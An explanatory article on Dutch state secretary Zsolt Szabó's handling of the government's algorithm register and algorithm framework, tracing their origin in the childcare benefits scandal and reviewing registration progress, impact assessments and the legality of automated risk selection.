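# Zsolt Szabó and the Dutch government's algorithm register and algorithm framework

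## The benefits scandal, the two instruments and Szabó's office

Zsolt Szabó was state secretary, or junior minister, for kingdom relations and digitalisation at the Dutch interior ministry from 2 July 2024 to 3 June 2025. He inherited two instruments that his predecessor, Alexandra van Huffelen, had set up to make the government's use of algorithms easier to see and check. The algorithm register (Algoritmeregister) is a public website on which Dutch government bodies describe the algorithms they use, from fixed rules written into software to models that learn from data. The algorithm framework (Algoritmekader) is the ministry's online collection of rules, measures and tools for using algorithms. Both originated in the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefits.

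### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' formal childcare costs, and in 2020 some 583,000 households received this allowance. The benefits office (Toeslagen), then a branch of the tax authority, paid an advance first and checked afterwards, an order politicians had chosen when they designed the system. This got money to parents quickly but left the system open to abuse, and any demand for repayment usually came long after the money was paid out. From 2011 political pressure turned the office towards fighting fraud. The pressure grew after the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. In the years that followed, parents who had committed no fraud received demands for repayment, sometimes of thousands of euros.

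After a tip in April 2017, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated one part of this, the office's handling of nationality. In July 2017 the tax authority assured the investigators that it held no data on second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to pick people for checks. Almost two years later the director of the benefits office conceded that this answer had been wrong or incomplete. The data protection authority published its findings in July 2020 as *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

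From 2013 the office used a risk-classification model to assess new applications and changes to existing ones. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications, which produced a scorecard that assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery. Each month the model used this scorecard to give every application a risk score between 0 and 1, and an official manually checked those with the highest scores. An employee put the number at 100, while the office wrote that it checked in principle everything above 0.8 and then added the next-highest scores to fill the remaining places. The official could not see which indicators had led to an application's high score. A high score could delay the advance, and the parent usually also received a request for documents. Once an official had approved the documents, the office paid the advance, including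 any arrears.

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. On the scorecard of May 2018, one value of this indicator carried 8 points and the other minus 1. The director told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that not being Dutch counted as a higher risk, but was never enough by itself for a high score. The model did not use second nationalities, so a Dutch applicant with another passport counted as Dutch, and all foreigners counted alike. The surviving scorecards and training results show the indicator in use from March 2016 to October 2018, though the tax authority said it had been used since 2013. The tax authority dropped the indicator because nationality no longer helped to predict which applications were wrong.

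Officials also used nationality in manual checks. In July 2013 the office ordered a monthly list of all applicants' nationalities to spot any sudden rise in claims from one group. In an email, an employee proposed an overview of the 2014 applications by "ethnicity", to compare with the previous year's list and see whether anything looked odd. The tax authority later explained that the employee had meant nationality. In two fraud investigations, Arena and Beilen, staff looked up every applicant of a particular nationality after a tip. Nobody can now establish how often staff actually produced the monthly list, because an employee deleted the queries.

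The authority concluded that the office had broken privacy law by keeping records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities, by using nationality in the model, and by using it in the search for organised fraud. It also judged the model's indicator and the fraud searches discriminatory, because distinguishing by nationality was disproportionate to its purpose. The cabinet accepted that foreign parents and parents with dual nationality had been more likely to be checked for that reason alone. It added that the authority had found discrimination by nationality, not by ethnicity or race.

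The model selected people and delayed their money, and for at least two and a half years it was biased against foreigners. The harm of judging parents to be fraudsters and setting the sums they had to repay came from the law and the people who applied it, not from the model. The national ombudsman had already called the office's approach disproportionately harsh in 2017, and an advisory committee found that the office had deliberately sought out the limits of enforcement and crossed them. In February 2024 *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law"), the report of an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer (the lower house of parliament), concluded that all three branches of the state, including lawmakers and the courts, had been blind in a hardened political climate, and that lives had been crushed as a result.

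Accounts of the scandal often treat the risk model, an official's list of nationalities and the repayment demands as one problem. In *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, their proposal for a law on testing risk-profiling algorithms, the MPs Six Dijkstra and Kathmann name the thoughtless use of algorithms as the root cause. The 2020 findings support a narrower claim. A public register might have revealed the model and, if the entry was candid, its nationality indicator. It probably would not have revealed the official's list, and it could not have made the repayment demands less harsh.

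### From the Klaver motion to the end-2025 target

The idea of a national register came out of the parliamentary debate of 19 January 2021 on *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the report of an earlier committee. As the cabinet later recalled, the committee had found that the handling of childcare benefits violated the basic principles of the rule of law. Jesse Klaver of the green party GroenLinks tabled a motion, a request to the government that carries political weight but is not law. Seven others co-signed it, including Rob Jetten, who became prime minister in February 2026.

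In *Motie van het lid Klaver c.s* (2021), Klaver, Azarkan and colleagues argued that deleting nationality from a model does not make it safe, because a place of birth, a postcode or even an IP address can be used to build the same profile. They asked the government to stop using nationality, ethnicity and place of birth in all its blacklists and risk models, including self-learning models. They also asked for a register of the algorithms the government uses, listing each one's purpose and datasets, so that everyone could watch for discrimination. The cabinet later confirmed that the house had adopted the motion. Laurens Dassen of the party Volt asked in a further motion for the register to be compulsory.

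Van Huffelen was responsible for carrying this out. She had worked on compensation for the parents as state secretary for finance from January 2020, before moving to the interior ministry in January 2022. She announced both a register and a framework in a letter to parliament of 7 October 2022, the interior ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*.

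The register went online on 21 December 2022. A government letter of 2025 puts the launch in early 2022, but that must be a mistake, because Van Huffelen announced it to parliament in the ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris* of 21 December 2022. She called it a first version. Her staff had entered the data by hand, in consultation with the bodies concerned, using a standard form. Its questions included an algorithm's purpose and impact, and whether anyone had analysed the risks before it came into use. The form drew on the national audit office's test for algorithms and on existing registers such as Amsterdam's. Van Huffelen also made each government body responsible for disclosing its algorithms and for the quality of what it publishes, a principle that has shaped the register ever since.

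Half a year later, in the *Brief van de staatssecretaris* of 7 July 2023, Van Huffelen drew on earlier studies to name three causes of trouble with government algorithms. Developers worked without clear criteria set in advance, checks on their choices came too late, and existing controls worked poorly because it was not always clear whether a government body used an algorithm or how it performed. The framework was meant to help with the criteria and the timing of checks, and the register with the lack of visibility.

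The same letter contained the promise by which parliament would later judge Szabó. The number of registered algorithms had barely grown since the launch, and Van Huffelen wrote that this had to improve. She had agreed with all ministries that the register would be up to date "in 2025" and include at least the high-risk algorithms. The letter gives no month, but ministries soon took the promise to mean the end of that year. The economic affairs ministry was already planning on that basis (Ministerie van EZK, 2023), and the end of 2025 remained the accepted deadline. The agreement was between members of one cabinet and carried no penalty, and Van Huffelen was no longer in office in 2025.

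### What belongs in the register, and what the framework is

The guidance for the register sorts algorithms into four categories, which the finance ministry set out for parliament in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de minister en de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2025):

- Category A: high-risk AI systems, meaning those that the EU's AI Act places under its heavier duties because of what they are used for.
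- Category B: impactful algorithms, which affect people or organisations without being high-risk under the Act.
- Category C: algorithms that a body publishes for some other reason.
- Category D: algorithms that fall under an exemption.

Most of the algorithms that the finance ministry had found within its own organisation were in category B, including all 48 that Dutch customs had registered by June 2025.

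An algorithm used by DUO, the education ministry's agency that pays student grants, is an example of the exemption. It selected students for checks on whether they really lived away from their parents, which entitled them to a higher grant. In 2023 it emerged that the algorithm had indirectly discriminated. It still falls under category D, because government bodies need not publish details that would help people cheat. In an internal memo, the Ministerie van OCW's *Plannings- en voortgangsbrief OCW over vulling van het rijksbrede Algoritmeregister* (2025), officials reported that DUO meant to publish what it safely could about its category D algorithms once it had dealt with category B. DUO had nothing to publish yet about the student-check algorithm, because the algorithm was out of use and being redesigned.

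Van Huffelen's agreement with the ministries covered "at least" the high-risk systems, which are category A. But in June 2025 the benefits office, where this history began, told parliament through the Ministerie van Financiën that it had no algorithms in category A and 26 clusters of them in category B. A ministry could therefore meet the end-2025 target without registering any of those 26 clusters.

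The framework, by contrast, is guidance for officials at every level of government who design, buy, test or are responsible for an algorithm. Van Huffelen sent parliament the first version, called the implementation framework (Implementatiekader), with her letter of July 2023. It combines binding legal rules with non-binding recommendations, and includes a human rights assessment known as the IAMA. She said it was not a checklist. Following it does not by itself satisfy any legal duty, and its users still have to make their own judgments.

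### Szabó's office and its limits

Szabó sat in the lower house for the conservative-liberal VVD from June 2003 to November 2006 and was its spokesman on ICT. In 2004 he asked a state secretary to account for the open-source software in her department, wanting to prevent what he called "OSS fetishism" in government. He later became a vice president of the IT consultancy Capgemini. In 2024 he gave up his VVD membership and joined Dick Schoof's cabinet for the right-wing populist Party for Freedom (PVV). Judith Uitermark served alongside him as interior minister.

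The Dutch state secretary for digitalisation cannot order another minister's officials to publish anything, because each minister answers to parliament for his or her own ministry. In the October 2022 letter, Van Huffelen wrote that her responsibility for ICT in the central government allowed her to open talks with the ministries and record working methods with them. The government's central chief information officer could then ask a ministry's own information officer for a formal opinion on a risky project. She could only talk with municipalities, provinces and water boards, in the hope of reaching an administrative agreement. When MPs questioned her in 2023 about gaps in the register, she told the Tweede Kamer (2023) that she reminded public bodies to publish and raised the matter with her cabinet colleagues.

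The influence weakens further down the chain. According to the Ministerie van OCW, the education ministry's own board decides whether an entry appears. Some bodies in the ministry's field are legally independent of it and decide for themselves, and the ministry can only tell them what it expects.

A binding obligation requires an act of parliament. A state secretary can draft a bill and defend it, but needs the cabinet's agreement to submit it and both houses to pass it. MPs were impatient with the softer methods well before Szabó took office. In February 2023, Stephan van Baarle of the party DENK complained in a committee debate that Van Huffelen handed out manuals freely and very often spoke of encouraging bodies rather than obliging them (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023).

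Szabó worked within the same limits and held office for less than a year. He resigned when the PVV left the cabinet in June 2025, and Eddie van Marum, already a state secretary at the interior ministry, took over the digitalisation portfolio that month. Jetten's cabinet succeeded Schoof's in February 2026.

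## How the register was filled and how far it got

Each government body fills its own part of the register. Following the interior ministry's guidance, the Handreiking Algoritmeregister, officials list the algorithms the body uses, sort them into the four categories, write descriptions of those they plan to publish, check the descriptions and put them online. By September 2025 the register held 1,000 entries, but nobody knew how many it should hold.

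### From inventory to publication

On 28 January 2025 two parliamentary committees questioned Szabó about the government's algorithms. Valize, an MP for the PVV, asked how it could be so complicated to describe a simple algorithm and add it to the register. According to the Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, Szabó answered that government bodies need a lot of time, first to find out which algorithms they use and then to describe each one correctly and in language people understand. He promised to look for ways to give the people who do this work more guidance.

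The inventory is slow partly because each ministry is made up of separate organisations. The justice and asylum ministries have more than 40 agencies between them. The health ministry's *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2025) lists eleven organisations. By July 2025 all eleven had finished looking for high-risk AI systems. Three were still looking for impactful algorithms, although Szabó had told MPs in January that, as far as he knew, the ministries had completed an inventory.

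Inventories also go out of date. The economic affairs ministry's agencies redesign algorithms, move them to new tasks or stop using them, and new European guidance can change how the law classifies them. The ministry therefore planned to repeat its inventory at least once a year (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025).

Ministries treat publishing algorithms in categories A and B as mandatory, although no law requires it. When Vermeer, an MP for the farmers' party BBB, asked who decides what counts as high risk, Szabó pointed to the guidance, which each body applies to its own algorithms. Similar uses can end up in different categories. The Sociale Verzekeringsbank, which pays state pensions and child benefit, has two algorithms for automated risk selection, which pick out cases for further checks. One is in category A and the other in category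 B, according to the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2025).

The description goes into a form with compulsory and optional fields. Szabó told MPs that the compulsory fields hold the most important information. Bodies do not always fill in the optional field for a reference to a human rights assessment, or the field for the data an algorithm uses. Klaver's 2021 motion had asked for a register that listed each algorithm's datasets, so a published entry can still lack information parliament wanted from the start. Szabó said he would press organisations to complete more of the fields.

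The justice and asylum ministries reported that careful documentation took the most effort (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid*, 2025). They set up a project group in 2023 that helps agencies write their entries in plain Dutch, and they present new entries twice a year. If publication could cause harm, for example to a criminal investigation, the agency decides what it can safely disclose and keeps an internal record. Kathmann doubted that good descriptions would be enough. She told a fellow MP in the January debate that even with a full register, people would still wonder what the algorithms actually did. Later that evening she said that only 9% of the Dutch knew what an algorithm register was.

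Progress within the finance ministry was uneven. In December 2024 it counted 24 entries, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2024). Six months later the Ministerie van Financiën counted 98. Customs had gone from one entry to 48 and the tax authority from 13 to 35, but the benefits office, whose conduct had led to the register, still had five. Over the same months, the benefits office's list of category B clusters had grown from 22 to 26. The office postponed its completion date from 2025 to 2026, partly because of new algorithms and partly because it was short of staff.

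### What the counts measure

| Date | Algorithms in the register |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | 340 |
| 1 January 2025 | 675 |
| 27 January 2025 | 721 |
| 9 September 2025 | 1,000 |

Valize gave the first and third figures in the January debate. The other two come from a letter that Szabó's successor, Van Marum, wrote for the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations.

Szabó told MPs that the register was filling faster. The ministry had written to government bodies in 2024, and he wanted to see before the summer whether this had worked or had produced only a single burst of entries. The pace appears to have held steady, at about 38 new entries a month from April 2024 to the end of that year and about 39 a month from then until September 2025.

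The number of entries is a crude measure of openness because entries vary widely. The health ministry's nine include a tool that standardises Excel files and another that removes duplicate WhatsApp messages. Only two of the nine are in category B. The other seven are in category C, which public bodies publish by choice. An entry can also cover several algorithms. By June 2025, the tax authority had covered 39 of its algorithms in 35 entries.

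In July 2025, the justice and asylum ministries had identified 32 algorithms that they were supposed to publish, but only 14 of them were in the register. These figures are especially easy to misread because the ministries also had 32 entries in the register. The other 18 entries were in category C and were not among the algorithms they were supposed to publish.

### The disputed percentages

In the January debate, three MPs said that the register contained 2% of the government's algorithms, or of a subset of them. A fourth, Ergin of DENK, said 5%. Two MPs put the total number of government algorithms at 16,000. These figures come from different sources and measure different things.

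Koekkoek of Volt said that the 600 registered algorithms were 2% of those with a direct impact on citizens, and that the government used an estimated 16,000 algorithms in all. These figures are inconsistent, because if 600 were 2% of the algorithms with a direct impact, there would be 30,000 of those, almost twice her total for all algorithms.

Kathmann attributed the 2% to the Open State Foundation, which campaigns for open government, and called it a share of all government algorithms. Valize attributed the 16,000 to the newspaper de Volkskrant, which had published it the day before as a cautious estimate. The two figures would be consistent if the 2% dated from the spring of 2024, when the register held 340 algorithms, or 2.1% of 16,000. That is only a guess, as none of the MPs gave a date for the 2%.

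Ergin gave no source for the 5%, saying only that it had emerged the year before. It matches a finding in the national audit office's 2024 report, which covered only AI systems in central government. The audit office's percentage therefore excludes municipalities and the many algorithms that follow fixed rules. By 20 February Ergin was saying 4%, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*. That is roughly the register's size at the time divided by 16,000.

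When Ergin asked for the current percentage, Szabó replied that nobody knew the total number of impactful algorithms in government. The answer was fair but awkward, since the register had launched two years earlier. He did not play down the problem, however, and said that something would have gone badly wrong if he were still in office in twelve years and had to report a rise from 2% to 4%.

The register was never meant to hold every algorithm, so 16,000 is the wrong total to measure it against. The competition authority, ACM, had about 50 algorithms in 2025, none of them in category A or B, so it could have published nothing and still done everything the ministries had agreed.

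A better measure is the share of a body's category A and B algorithms that it has registered. By the summer of 2025, customs had published all 48 of its algorithms in these categories, and the justice and asylum ministries had published 14 of their 32 (44%). The tax authority had dealt with 39 of its 84. These shares are far higher than any MPs quoted, but they are accurate only if each body found all its algorithms and classified them correctly. Van Marum later asked the government's own auditors to check the register's quality and completeness.

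### The end-2025 target and the ministries' plans

The end-2025 target that Szabó inherited covered only high-risk AI systems. He told MPs that this was partly because of the coming AI Act and partly because parliament had asked for all high-risk AI systems to go into the register, in a June 2023 motion by the MP Dekker-Abdulaziz. Because of that motion, ministries also undertook to register any new high-risk system straight away.

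Szabó gave two different dates in the debate on 28 January. In his opening remarks he said that the ministries had promised to register their high-risk systems by 1 February 2025, which was four days away. Later he said the systems would be in the register before the end of the year, as the ministries had agreed. The first date must have been a slip. He may have been thinking of the AI Act's first obligations, which took effect on 2 February.

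Six Dijkstra wanted to extend the effort to category B, which includes most algorithms for automated risk selection. On 20 February he tabled a motion asking every ministry to send parliament a plan for registering its impactful algorithms before the summer. It also asked for a progress letter at the end of 2025, with each ministry's figures for both categories and a statement of whether the algorithms met the legal requirements. Szabó left the decision to the house, which adopted the motion.

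In the same debate, Szabó advised against a motion by Ergin for a list of all algorithms that affect people before an official has meaningfully reviewed their case. Szabó said that filling the register already met this request. Ergin objected that the register was nearly empty and that its entries required far more information than the simple list he wanted. Ergin had the better argument on this point, because a register containing an unknown share of the algorithms cannot replace a complete list.

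The ministries' plans began to arrive in June 2025, just after Szabó had resigned. Besides the five ministries already mentioned, several others replied, including these three:

- The climate ministry had no entries, according to the Ministerie van Klimaat en Groene Groei's *Brief van de Minister van Klimaat en Groene Groei* (2025). It had not found any algorithms in category A or B either, so it had not fallen behind.
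- The agriculture ministry had two entries and expected to have four algorithms in category B, according to the Ministerie van Landbouw, Visserij, Voedselzekerheid en Natuur's *Brief van de Minister van Landbouw, Visserij, Voedselzekerheid en Natuur* (2025).
- The interior ministry, which runs the register, had 21, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Planning en voortgang Algoritmeregister impactvolle algoritmen juli 2025* (2025). Only one of them came from the core ministry itself.

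| Ministry | Date of reply (2025) | Entries | High-risk AI systems (A) | Planned date for impactful algorithms (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 11 June | 98 | none | 2025; benefits office 2026 |
| Climate | 18 June | 0 | none | March 2026, if it finds any |
| Social affairs | 26 June | 34 | 1, registered | mostly 2025, some possibly in 2026 |
| Health | 1 July | 9 | none | 2026 |
| Interior | 4 July | 21 | number not given | end of 2026 |
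| Justice and asylum | 11 July | 32 | 10, of which 3 registered | end of 2025 |
| Agriculture | 17 July | 2 | none | first half of 2026 |
| Economic affairs | 14 August | 19 | 1, registered | March 2026 |

The interior ministry had been urging others to hurry, but it gave itself until the end of 2026, the latest date in the table. The ministries of the interior, health, economic affairs, climate and agriculture also set a modest goal for the end of 2025, that their organisations would have published at least one impactful algorithm, if they had any.

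The entries in the table add up to 215, but five appear twice. Those five belong to two bodies that deal with earthquake damage in Groningen and were moving from the economic affairs ministry to the interior ministry that summer. Without the duplicates, there are 210 entries, about a fifth of the 1,000 Van Marum reported in September. The rest came from the other ministries and from bodies such as municipalities, to which the end-2025 target did not apply. The register's overall growth is therefore a poor measure of whether the ministries were keeping their promise.

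Five of the ministries in the table warned that ICT staff were scarce and had other work, such as modernising old systems. Their sentences were almost identical, evidently from a shared template, so they count as one explanation rather than five separate findings. The explanation is still plausible, because the benefits office gave the same reason for its own delay, and the *Jaarrapportage Bedrijfsvoering Rijk 2025* describes a similar problem in information security, where ministries had to cut spending and could not find enough specialists.

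The plans for high-risk systems were much closer to completion. The seven replies in the table that gave a number listed 12 such systems, five of which were already in the register. The other seven all belonged to the justice and asylum ministries, which said they were on course to publish them before the end of 2025. The target therefore looked achievable, but these figures left out the 45 category B algorithms that the tax authority still had to deal with.

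Van Marum promised parliament a progress letter for the end of 2025. The ministries were also due to report their results in the annual operations report (Jaarrapportage Bedrijfsvoering Rijk), where they state how many algorithms they have registered. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties sent parliament the edition covering 2025 on 20 May 2026. It remains unconfirmed whether the seven justice and asylum systems entered the register on time and whether the ministries as a whole met the target.

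## The algorithm framework and impact assessments

The framework is meant to guide the work a public body does, before and after it starts using an algorithm, to make the algorithm fair and lawful. A register entry describes the algorithm but does not ensure either. The interior ministry renamed Van Huffelen's implementation framework the Algoritmekader in 2024 and turned it into a website, with help from experts inside and outside government.

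### From design to monitoring

In a March 2025 letter to the Senate, Szabó (2025) wrote that the website lists the laws that apply to algorithms and AI systems, measures for complying with them, practical examples and tools. Users can also view the rules by phase of an algorithm's life, from problem analysis and design through data preparation, development, testing, implementation and monitoring to phasing out.

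Suppose a municipality wants a model to select benefit claims for fraud checks. During the problem analysis, officials write down what they want to achieve and ask whether they need a model, since a random sample or a simple rule might do. They also establish which law allows them to use claimants' data for this purpose. When they choose the data in the next phases, leaving out nationality is not enough, because a postcode can stand in for it, as Klaver pointed out in a 2021 motion. Privacy law also requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, which normally includes selecting people for fraud checks.

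Before launch, testers check whether the model works as designed, how accurate it is and whether it picks some groups more often without good reason. The framework offers tools for this last test. The municipality then trains the officials who will handle the selected claims and enters the model in the register. Once the model is running, the municipality has to repeat the test for bias, because claimants, rules and data all change. For this, officials also need to check some claims at random, because if they check only the claims the model selects, they never find out about errors in the others.

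The municipality must carry out the DPIA and must not discriminate, but it can decide whether to do the broader human rights assessment that the framework recommends.

In March 2023, Van Huffelen promised Senator Prins that the government would regularly evaluate algorithmic decision-making for unwanted effects and that the framework would cover this. Szabó wrote in his letter that the framework now fulfilled this promise by showing in which phases, including monitoring, public bodies should test for such effects. That fulfilled the part about the framework, but the letter gave no evidence that public bodies were carrying out the evaluations.

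Szabó wanted the framework to bring scattered guidance together. In the January 2025 debate he told the Tweede Kamer that white papers, guides and frameworks would otherwise become a maze, and that public bodies were asking him to harmonise them. The ministry also held webinars and consultation hours, where officials mostly wanted to know what the AI Act meant for them and how to divide responsibility for algorithms within their organisations. Szabó admitted that many of the systems MPs worried about predated both the register and the framework, so the government had to catch up.

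The data protection authority supported the framework's breadth in its February 2025 report on algorithm risks. It advised the interior ministry to add the European standards then being drafted for high-risk AI, and Van Marum accepted this advice in the ministry's response (Ministerie van BZK, 2025).

### The human rights assessment

The best-known tool in the framework is the IAMA, the Impact Assessment for Human Rights and Algorithms, which Utrecht University developed for the interior ministry in 2021. It is a structured discussion with written answers, and it does not produce a score. The 2021 version has four parts:

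- **Why:** What problem should the algorithm solve, which public values are at stake, and what is the legal basis?
- **What:** Which data will the algorithm use, how good are they, and could they contain bias? Why this type of algorithm, and can anyone explain its results?
- **How:** What will officials do with the output, how much room do they have to depart from it, and who will supervise its use?
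- **Human rights:** Which rights does the algorithm affect, and how seriously? Does it achieve its aim, would something less intrusive work, and is the aim important enough to justify the interference?

The discussion needs people with different kinds of knowledge, usually a project leader, a lawyer, a data scientist and someone who knows the policy field. Depending on the question, the developer, the privacy officer, an ethics adviser or representatives of the people affected may also join. The last part could be decisive for the municipality's fraud model, because the team would struggle to justify profiling every claimant if the model found hardly more errors than a random sample.

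No law requires the IAMA. Van Marum's *Verzamelbrief digitalisering december 2025* (2025) recounts that in 2022 central government organisations agreed to assess the human rights impact of new high-risk AI systems, using the IAMA or something similar. The agreement does not cover systems already in use or the impactful algorithms in category B. The benefits office had only category B algorithms, so it did not have to assess any of them.

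Szabó said in January 2025 that he was pleased to see public bodies using the IAMA more and more. He wanted to find out which tools worked best for which questions, and he promised to urge other layers of government to take them seriously at the start of a project. According to Open State's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024), the register held 610 algorithms on 2 December 2024. Public bodies reported an IAMA for only 15 of them and a DPIA for only 127. They could tick a box to say that they had done an assessment, but the register did not contain the assessments. Open State suggested that IAMAs were rare because the tool was fairly new and not compulsory. The second explanation is more convincing, since the IAMA had been available for more than three years. Some bodies may also have done an assessment without reporting it, because the field is optional.

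In the December 2025 letter, Van Marum told the Senate that the ministry was exploring whether to make human rights assessments "more binding" for certain types of algorithm. This required consulting ministries, their agencies and local government, and he promised an answer before the end of 2026. The ministry was also updating the IAMA and planned to distribute the new version early in 2026.

The AI Act similarly requires public bodies to assess the consequences for fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. The body must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect and what harm it could do them. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Van Marum's letter gives 3 August 2026 as the starting date, a day later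 than the date in the original Act. By the time he wrote, the European Commission had proposed, in November 2025, postponing the rules for this group of high-risk systems to December 2027 at the latest. The August 2026 date would stand only if the European Parliament and the member states did not adopt the change in time.

### When a computer may choose whom to check

No impact assessment could settle the legal question of whether the government needs a specific law before it uses automated risk selection, in which a computer chooses whom to check. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, in principle forbids decisions made entirely by computer if they have legal effects or affect someone to a similarly significant degree. Dutch law lifts this ban for public bodies, but not for decisions based on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's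 reliability.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the ban broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank almost always follows the score. Three months later the Dutch state's lawyer advised that automated selection for a manual check probably also affected people significantly, while stressing how uncertain this was. If so, many of the government's selection tools might have had no legal basis. The finance ministry asked the data protection authority for a second opinion.

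The answer, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), was more lenient. The authority kept a broad view of profiling, writing that a model that marks 1% of applications as risky has also profiled the other 99%, by giving them a low-risk profile. But profiling is not forbidden in itself. The ban depends on whether the consequences are significant, and neither the time or effort an ordinary check takes nor a greater chance that it will reveal mistakes normally counts as significant. A public body can therefore select people by computer without a specific law, as long as any consequences follow only after "meaningful human intervention".

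To intervene meaningfully, an official must know how the algorithm works, understand how it influences the final decision and be able to judge whether the algorithm was right to select a case. The benefits office's old risk model would probably have failed this test, because officials there could not see what had produced a high score.

The authority set further conditions:

- The body must investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination before it starts, and reassess that risk periodically.
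- It must not automatically store the outcome for other uses, or share it, without a specific law that allows this.
- It must watch for lasting or repeated effects, for example if the same people are selected again and again.
- It must state in its final decision that it used automated risk selection.

Ergin of DENK thought the cabinet was relying on a more permissive reading than the European court's. Szabó replied that he assumed the authority knew European law, and that the cabinet followed its advice because explaining the GDPR was part of its job. Ergin had a point, since the court has the final say and the authority wrote that it could not give a binding definition of a significant effect. But the two readings are closer than he suggested. The court treated SCHUFA's score as a decision because banks almost always followed it. If an official routinely accepted the computer's flags, the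 same problem would arise under the authority's reading.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how officials behave. Vermeer of the BBB observed that the way a profile is presented to officials strongly influences the conclusions they draw from it. Kathmann feared that in practice officials too often accepted an algorithm's results uncritically. Szabó could not say whether they were right, but he expected a survey of public service bodies to provide the answer.

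### The dropped inventory and the survey

In March 2024 the MP Folkert Idsinga asked for a list of all potentially illegal algorithms in the ministries. By October he was state secretary for taxation, and the authority addressed its advice to him. On 3 December Szabó and the state secretaries for justice and finance told parliament that they did not intend to draw up a separate list.

The letter from the Ministeries van BZK, JenV en Financiën (2024) gave two reasons. The state's lawyer had prompted the request, and the authority had since concluded that selection tools did not fall under the ban. An extra inventory would also burden the people who were filling the register and carrying out risk analyses. The ministers wanted to use the register for the overview instead.

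The practical reason was fair, given how slowly the register was filling. The legal reason was weaker, because the authority had explained when a selection tool is lawful but had not examined any tools. It also said it had not established whether public bodies were breaking the law. In the January debate, Szabó admitted that he could not rule out illegal algorithms. He also did not know whether the government's risk profiles met all the authority's conditions.

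The same December letter announced that the Netwerk van Publieke Dienstverleners, a network of public service bodies, would organise an analysis of selection tools in practice. When Szabó described this in January as an extensive survey, Six Dijkstra was confused, because the cabinet had refused to make an inventory for lack of capacity and now seemed to be making one. Szabó first said the survey was about human intervention and personal data. Later that evening he explained that each organisation would describe how two of its selection tools met the authority's conditions.

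A sample of two tools per organisation is not a full inventory, so this should have settled the matter. But when Six Dijkstra asked whether both exercises would lead to the same list, Szabó said that this was correct and that they were simply parallel. He then said that the inventory had been about illegal practices, and that according to the authority these practices were not illegal. Six Dijkstra replied that Szabó might have given himself more work, since he would now also have to check each algorithm against the conditions. The MPs were right that the explanation was inconsistent, but the survey's design was a more serious problem for them. Six Dijkstra had asked for a government-wide list of the risk-profiling algorithms that failed the conditions, with a date for repairing each one, and a sample could not produce that.

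The survey's recommendations suggest that the problems were partly basic. The Ministerie van BZK's response, *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, reports that the researchers first advised public service bodies to make sure they had adequately implemented the GDPR, which had applied since 2018. To do that, the bodies needed to have their information management in order. The network called for a joint, government-wide approach, which the ministry supported. The network also warned that adding rules too early could make selection tools harder to use or unworkable.

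More specific evidence came from the tax authority (Belastingdienst), one of the bodies whose selection tools had prompted the legal advice. In March 2025 the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) asked it how it used these tools. After the answers, the data protection authority seriously doubted that the tax authority was meeting the conditions in practice, and asked it for a plan. An internal Belastingdienst note lists three concerns: the tax authority might not be able to show that its selection criteria were objective and lawful; it did not check systematically and periodically for discrimination; and it did not always follow a selection with meaningful human intervention, or could not yet prove that it did.

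These doubts about compliance did not amount to a finding that every tool was illegal, but they still undermine the cabinet's legal reason for dropping the inventory. Under the authority's advice, whether a tool was lawful depended on how a public body used it, and a large user of such tools could not show that it was using them properly.

### The scientific standard and the five stars

The four parties that formed Szabó's cabinet had also agreed, in May 2024, to go beyond guidance and introduce a scientific standard for the models and algorithms that the government uses. Models and algorithms were to be public and traceable, and a "package leaflet" (bijsluiter), like the one that comes with medicine, was to explain what they were and were not suitable for. In January 2025, against the cabinet's advice, the house adopted a motion by Pieter Omtzigt and Six Dijkstra, both of the coalition party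 NSC, asking how the cabinet would draw up and enforce the standard and what the leaflet would look like.

Szabó promised a reply before April and sent it on 9 May. In the letter, the Ministerie van BZK (2025) wrote that Leiden University would study which theories and tools were available for validating and verifying models and for being open about them. The university would also consider how to make the standard traceable and enforceable, and finish in the last quarter of 2025. Separately, a panel of academics at a conference in June would discuss how governments should choose a model. Szabó would report on the standard and the leaflet at the end of the year.

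The letter set out a research plan and left all three of the motion's questions open. The coalition had made its promise a year earlier, and Szabó resigned less than four weeks after sending the letter. By then he had produced neither a standard nor a leaflet, and his successor became responsible for the reports due at the end of 2025.

The letter was also supposed to address the five-star model, a proposal for measuring how open a public body is about an algorithm. Open State had presented it in December 2024 with the consultancy The Green Land and other partners, after interviewing experts and consulting a panel of citizens. Kathmann explained in the January debate that an algorithm earns one star if it is published, two if it is explained, three if it is checked, four if others can test it and five if it is open.

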